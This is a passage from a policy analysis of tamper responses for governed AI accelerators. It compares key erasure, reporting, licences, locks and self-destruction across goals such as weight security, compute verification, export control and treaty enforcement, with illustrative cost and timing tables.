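Cost is also unlikely to be an obstacle. CSIS estimates that location checks would need a firmware update costing under $1 million and a server network costing $2.5–12.5 million a year. It thinks chipmakers worry more about how foreign customers would react, and compares the situation to that of the F-35 fighter. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the jet partly because its software gives the US control over it.

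The technology trade group ITI makes the same commercial argument in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. It warns that a tracking mandate would "create the impression of deepening U.S. government control" and push customers toward other suppliers. ITI calls the concerns of US allies "unfounded", so its objection is about what buyers believe. Such beliefs still hurt a company trying to sell chips, but they are not evidence that the chips would be unsafe.

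The supporters' reply works for a bill that only requires chips' locations to be checked, but not for a governed chip that locks or destroys itself, because such a chip does have a disabling function. Keeping the trigger local answers the objection about remote shutdown. Petrie and Aarne want the design to be open source so that outsiders can check it for backdoors, but a buyer in China would still have to trust that the factory had built the published design. Reber's complaint that a kill switch is beyond the user's control has no technical answer, since a governed chip that its owner could overrule would not enforce anything.

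## Which response suits which governance goal

The right response depends mostly on how soon after a break-in the harm occurs, and on whether anyone can reach the chip before then.

### Keeping model weights secret

Nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights. Copying a terabyte of weights over a link that carries one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, so a guard might interrupt it. But a thief who already has an encrypted copy needs only the decryption key, which is a few hundred bits long and can leak in a fraction of a second.

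The chip's owner wants the enclosure to resist tampering, and the owner's staff can inspect the chip at any time, but they would arrive too late to save a key. The mildest sufficient response is therefore to erase the keys automatically, along with any weights in readable form. Petrie and Aarne put an H100's memory bandwidth at about 3 terabytes per second, so overwriting its 80 gigabytes would take about 27 milliseconds. Erasing a key takes far less time, so the chip should do that first. Destroying the accelerator afterwards adds little protection.

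The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for attacks comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It calls for tamper protection around the compute cores and memory, where data is unencrypted while the chip works on it. It also notes that makers of commercial accelerators leave physical attacks out of their threat models. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs, according to VentureBeat. This should protect data from someone who taps a cable, but not from someone who gets inside the chip.

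*AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists a tamper-proof module for model weights among the things researchers still need to develop. The module would store the weights and do all the computing inside one sealed boundary. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), however, considers it possible to protect a whole building today with proven technology, if operators accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Both could be right, because walls and guards delay an intruder in ways that a module alone cannot.

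### Proving past or present use

When a developer tells a verifier that it trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations, the harm comes from the verifier believing a false claim, and the verifier usually has time to check. If each accelerator sustains 10^15 operations per second (an illustrative figure), one 72-chip rack would need more than four years to reach 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. To cheat faster, the developer has to tamper with more racks, so inspectors have more tampered racks to find.

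Petrie and Aarne conclude that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, provided nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. Once tampering is detected, the verifier can stop trusting what the chip signs and ask the owner to explain, without having to disable the chip. Seals, protected logs and random inspections are therefore sufficient in principle. Erasing the attestation key is still worthwhile, in case a thief tries to copy it before the next inspection.

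The verifier may not need to trust the accelerator. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that taps a cluster's network cables and records the traffic for later checks. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, adds enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections, at an estimated materials cost below 1% of the cluster's. The recorder on the cable would then be the equipment that most needs a tamper response, and a false alarm there might cost the owner a network tap instead of a $40,000 accelerator.

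### Finding diverted exports

A smuggled AI chip starts doing harm when its new owner starts using it, and may continue for years. Inspectors can visit the data center it was meant for, but probably not the one where it ended up.

The chip may also be impossible to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Satellites can find a data center with about 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, but one image classifier missed all four smaller sites in its sample, and a hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

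Smugglers can move the whole sealed unit without opening the enclosure, so a tamper response matters only if they try to disable a location check or a licence. For an established company that wants to keep buying chips, the mildest adequate response is to report a missed check promptly, as the Chip Security Act does. If the buyer might vanish, an expiring operating licence is better, because the chip stops working even if nobody finds it.

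Licences would also help when chips are genuinely lost. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a government could cheat by staging a plausible loss of chips. Proof that the missing chips were being refused licences would reassure other states whether the loss was real or staged.

### Enforcing domestic rules

A domestic regulator can send inspectors, question employees and take a company to court. It may not need a tamper response if the developer rents computing from a cloud provider, which can already suspend the developer's account. Governed chips would be more useful in data centers that developers run themselves.

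How quickly a chip must respond to tampering depends on the rule being enforced. A forbidden training run usually takes weeks or months, so it is probably enough to report the tampering, inspect the chip, and lock it if the owner can't explain the alarm. Rules on fine-tuning or running a model are harder to enforce this way. Aarne and Petrie note that tampering with even a few chips would allow some violations, and a dangerous model could do harm within hours of someone removing its safeguards. Chips that run such a model should lock automatically, before the inspection.

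Destroying the hardware would rarely be worthwhile here. The company remains within reach of the courts, and a regulator can seize an intact accelerator.

### Binding a state's future use

A treaty might commit a state not to train certain models for the next ten years. If that state openly breaks its promise, the harm can begin as soon as its engineers remove the restrictions from its chips, and inspectors may already have left by then.

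For this goal, Petrie and Aarne want tampering to permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the rule-checking logic or extract the keys. Petrie and colleagues note that deterrence fails against groups indifferent to punishment and states powerful enough to resist it.

A binding treaty needs chips that block forbidden work while intact and also disable themselves when opened. If a chip only measures and reports what it does, a state that has abandoned the treaty can ignore the reports and train whatever it likes without opening the enclosure, so the tamper response never triggers.

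### Ansari's case for tamper evidence

In the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari argues for a less demanding standard. Hardware only has to make cheating more expensive than complying for companies and well-resourced non-state groups, and ensure that attacks by states leave evidence that can be detected later. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which accounts for declared nuclear material, inspects sites and takes environmental samples, but cannot remotely disable a country's reactors.

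Most of the apparent disagreement with Petrie and Aarne comes from their different goals. They also consider tamper evidence enough for verification, and say that a system need not withstand every attack as long as most actors would lose more than they gain by cheating. Ansari includes hardware off-switches in the core of a treaty regime. But a state that can remove an off-switch, leaving only evidence of tampering, is restrained only while it cares about that evidence. In December 2002, for example, North Korea broke the IAEA's seals, which gave clear evidence of tampering but couldn't stop it, and expelled the agency's inspectors. It tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later.

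Researchers disagree about how far physical attacks scale. Ansari considers it economically implausible to edit or probe thousands of chips individually, even for a state, and worries more about a backdoor planted during manufacturing. Petrie and Aarne think a state could set up a systematic process to disable the governance hardware on many accelerators. Much depends on the time needed per chip. If 100 workstations each processed ten chips a day, a state could disable the governance hardware on 100,000 chips in 100 days. If each chip took a workstation a week, the same work would take about 19 years.

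Both could be right about different designs. Once a team has worked out how, a technician might quickly bypass a separate guarantee processor on a circuit board. If the rules are built into thousands of places on the die, bypassing them might take weeks of microscopic editing. That delay would itself restrain the state, so self-destruction would add less. Nobody has published the measurement that would settle this for an accelerator.

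Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches, and three include offline licences.

### When a binding treaty is less stable

Aarne and Petrie, two designers of binding chips, make the strongest argument against using them. They compare a treaty that only verifies what states do with one whose chips enforce a shared set of rules. The treaty with enforcement prevents a state from suddenly withdrawing, but they think the verification-only treaty would probably be more stable.

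They argue that if chips only verify compliance and one side cheats, the other can respond at once by dropping the limits too. If chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly found a way around them gets a head start, because its rival is still bound and has no workaround of its own.

A simplified version of their model shows the effect. Suppose a state values the present balance of power at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If *w* is its chance of winning after breaking the treaty first, and *c* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe:

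*value of breaking the treaty = (1 − c) × w × 1.5*

Breaking the treaty is attractive to a state with a 75% chance of winning unless the chance of catastrophe is at least 11%. If the rival's chips destroy themselves whenever its engineers try to remove their restrictions, the first state's chance of winning might rise to 90%. Only a chance of catastrophe of at least 26% would then deter it.

This argument assumes that one side can defeat the enclosure and the other can't. If neither can, binding chips hold both sides to the agreement. A weak enclosure is therefore worse in a treaty that relies on binding chips than in one that only verifies compliance, because it may bind only the state that didn't prepare to cheat. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a world where a few hours of rule-breaking could bring a decisive advantage, but did not find that particularly plausible in 2025.

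### The same alarm under three regimes

Suppose a track in the wall of an NVL72 rack's enclosure breaks. The rack records the alarm in a protected log, its 72 accelerators erase their attestation keys but can still compute, and a report goes out.

**Under an export licence.** In this case, a cloud company abroad owns a rack of American chips. BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, published terms for such companies in January 2025. They needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and mechanisms to "detect and defeat tampering". They also had to account for their chips twice a year, including lost and damaged ones, keep records for five years, and report tampering in transit within 30 days. One permitted security measure was an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

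(The legal status of these terms is untidy. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule behind them, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, but they still appeared in CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, a compilation of the regulations, in August 2026.)

Erasing keys wouldn't bother a smuggler's customer, who only wants to compute. Guards who respond to a tamper report within 15 minutes may find a technician replacing a pump, or someone loading the rack onto a truck. A company that plans to buy another 10,000 accelerators for $400 million has a strong reason to cooperate, because it won't want to lose its authorization over one rack. A front company set up for a single purchase has no such reason, so its chips need an expiring licence.

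**Under a domestic audit**, the regulator can suspend trust in the rack within minutes and inspect it the next day. Without the keys, the company can no longer prove what the rack's 72 chips are doing, which it must do to stay in business. If the log, the camera footage and the technician's account agree, the chips get new keys. If they don't, the regulator can start an investigation and order the company to switch off the rack.

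The same alarm could also come from a treaty member that has just expelled its inspectors. The other members would learn nothing new from the report, and they couldn't send anyone to look. Losing the keys wouldn't matter to a state that has stopped trying to prove compliance. Its engineers could remove the restrictions from this rack and move on to the other 1,400 or so.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe cutting the power to a monitored facility as a reliable last resort. After an expulsion, though, the state controls the power switch. They leave open what should happen after someone detects a violation.

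Permanent disablement would leave the state with fewer usable chips, such as the 5,000 out of 100,000 that survive when the response works 95% of the time. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would prohibit training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At an illustrative 10^15 operations per second per chip, the state would need:

| Size of training run | With all 100,000 chips | With the 5,000 survivors |
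|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 28 hours | 23 days |
| 10^27 operations | 116 days | 6.3 years |

Disabling the chips would give other states years to respond to the larger run but only about three weeks to respond to the smaller one. A treaty with a low limit therefore needs a mechanism that is more reliable as well as harsh. At a 99.9% success rate, 100 chips would survive, and the smaller run would take more than three years.

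### Combining the responses

One possible sequence is to record the alarm and erase exposed secrets immediately, then send a report, lock the accelerator, and destroy it only if there is strong evidence of an attack.

Few goals need the whole sequence. Protecting weights mainly requires erasure, although a lock is a sensible precaution in case the intruder has altered the chip. For verification, the chip can keep running while the verifier suspends its trust in it. Exporters and domestic regulators mainly need the report and the lock. Only a binding treaty clearly needs destruction, which must be automatic because the people who could authorize it may be unable to reach the chip.

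The threshold for strong evidence of tampering could depend on whether inspections are continuing. For example, the treaty body could send each chip a signed message every week confirming that inspectors still have access. A broken tamper-detection mesh would only lock the chip while these messages kept arriving, but would destroy it if they had stopped for a month.

In the example fleet, the loss needed to justify destroying a chip falls from $4.4 million at one attack a year to about $440 at 10,000 attacks a year.

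The messages would create new problems. A state could attack its chips before it expelled anyone. A rival on the treaty body could delay the messages, and dropping a crate would then destroy the hardware inside. Missing messages alone should therefore never cause a chip to be destroyed, and sending messages should require the agreement of several states but not all of them.

States would also have to check that the destructive step works. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing about one in every thousand finished devices, including checking whether tampering makes a device disable itself. In a fleet of 100,000, that would use up about 100 accelerators, worth $4 million. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

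A cruder version might be ready sooner. For early systems, Petrie and colleagues propose ordinary locks, seals and cameras, with sensors that wipe the memory and, optionally, the code the machine needs to boot. They also mention wiping boot data as a precaution in case an untrusted government seizes the chips. A capable state could probably restore the missing code, but a local official who confiscated a few racks might not be able to.

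### Where the goals conflict

Wiping all of a chip's storage after an alarm protects the model weights but can also destroy evidence of how the model was trained. In some proposed methods for proving how a developer trained a model, the developer saves copies of the weights during training, and the verifier later repeats parts of the run to see whether the results match. The wipe would delete those copies, so a developer that wanted to hide how it trained a model could trigger the alarm on purpose.

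A partial solution is to send the verifier a digest of each copy of the weights during training and keep the encrypted copies in another building. The digest reveals almost nothing about the weights but commits the developer to them. If the developer can't produce a matching copy later, the verifier should treat that as a failed check, whatever happened to the chip.

Secrecy also conflicts with live reporting. RAND's secure data centers use data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. If a diode only lets data in, weights can't leak out through it, but an "all OK" signal can't get out either. If it only lets data out, the verifier can't send in the random number that proves a reply is fresh. A facility could add a second, very slow channel for reports, but its owner would have to trust that nobody could hide part of a key in the reports.

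In-person inspections raise the same difficulty. Thiergart and colleagues would let only specially vetted people enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and only in pairs. But a treaty might send inspectors from the state whose spies those rules are meant to keep out. Seals on the outside of a rack would help, since an inspector can check them without seeing what is inside.

### Matching responses to goals

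Disabling hardware is the harshest response and the least ready. Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable, and chip registries and software location checks as near-term. Hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licences still require research and development. Ansari cites estimates that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely, so work that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Requiring these features is practical because chipmaking is concentrated, which Ansari expects to remain true until sometime between 2032 and 2036.

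The table gives the highest cost per false alarm at which each response is still worthwhile. It uses the example fleet's odds of 0.9 real alarms for every 100 false ones, and assumes that a real attack on one chip would cause a loss of $200 million for stolen weights, $100,000 for false claims about past use, $50,000 for a diverted chip, $200,000 for a broken domestic rule and $10 million for a broken treaty. These figures are all illustrative. Interrupting a large training run can cost more than several of the limits in the table, unless the lock waits for the next checkpoint.

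| Goal | Main adversary | Mildest adequate response | Tolerable cost of a false alarm | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep weights secret | Foreign intelligence service or rogue employee | Erase keys and readable weights at once | $1.8 million | Secure buildings possible now; sealed weight module still a research goal |
| Prove past or present use | Developer or state that fears exposure | Seals, logs and inspections; suspend trust | $900 | Inspections available now; network taps at the design stage |
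| Find diverted exports | Smuggler or front company | Report missed checks; let licences expire if the buyer may vanish | $450 | Location checks near-term; hardware-enforced licences need R&D |
| Enforce domestic rules | Company that fears penalties | Report and inspect; lock first if harm could be quick | $1,800 | Inspections and cloud controls available now; hardware locks need R&D |
| Bind a state's future use | State that breaks the treaty openly | Enforce rules on the chip; permanently disable it if opened | $90,000 | Needs R&D; no public demonstration on an accelerator |
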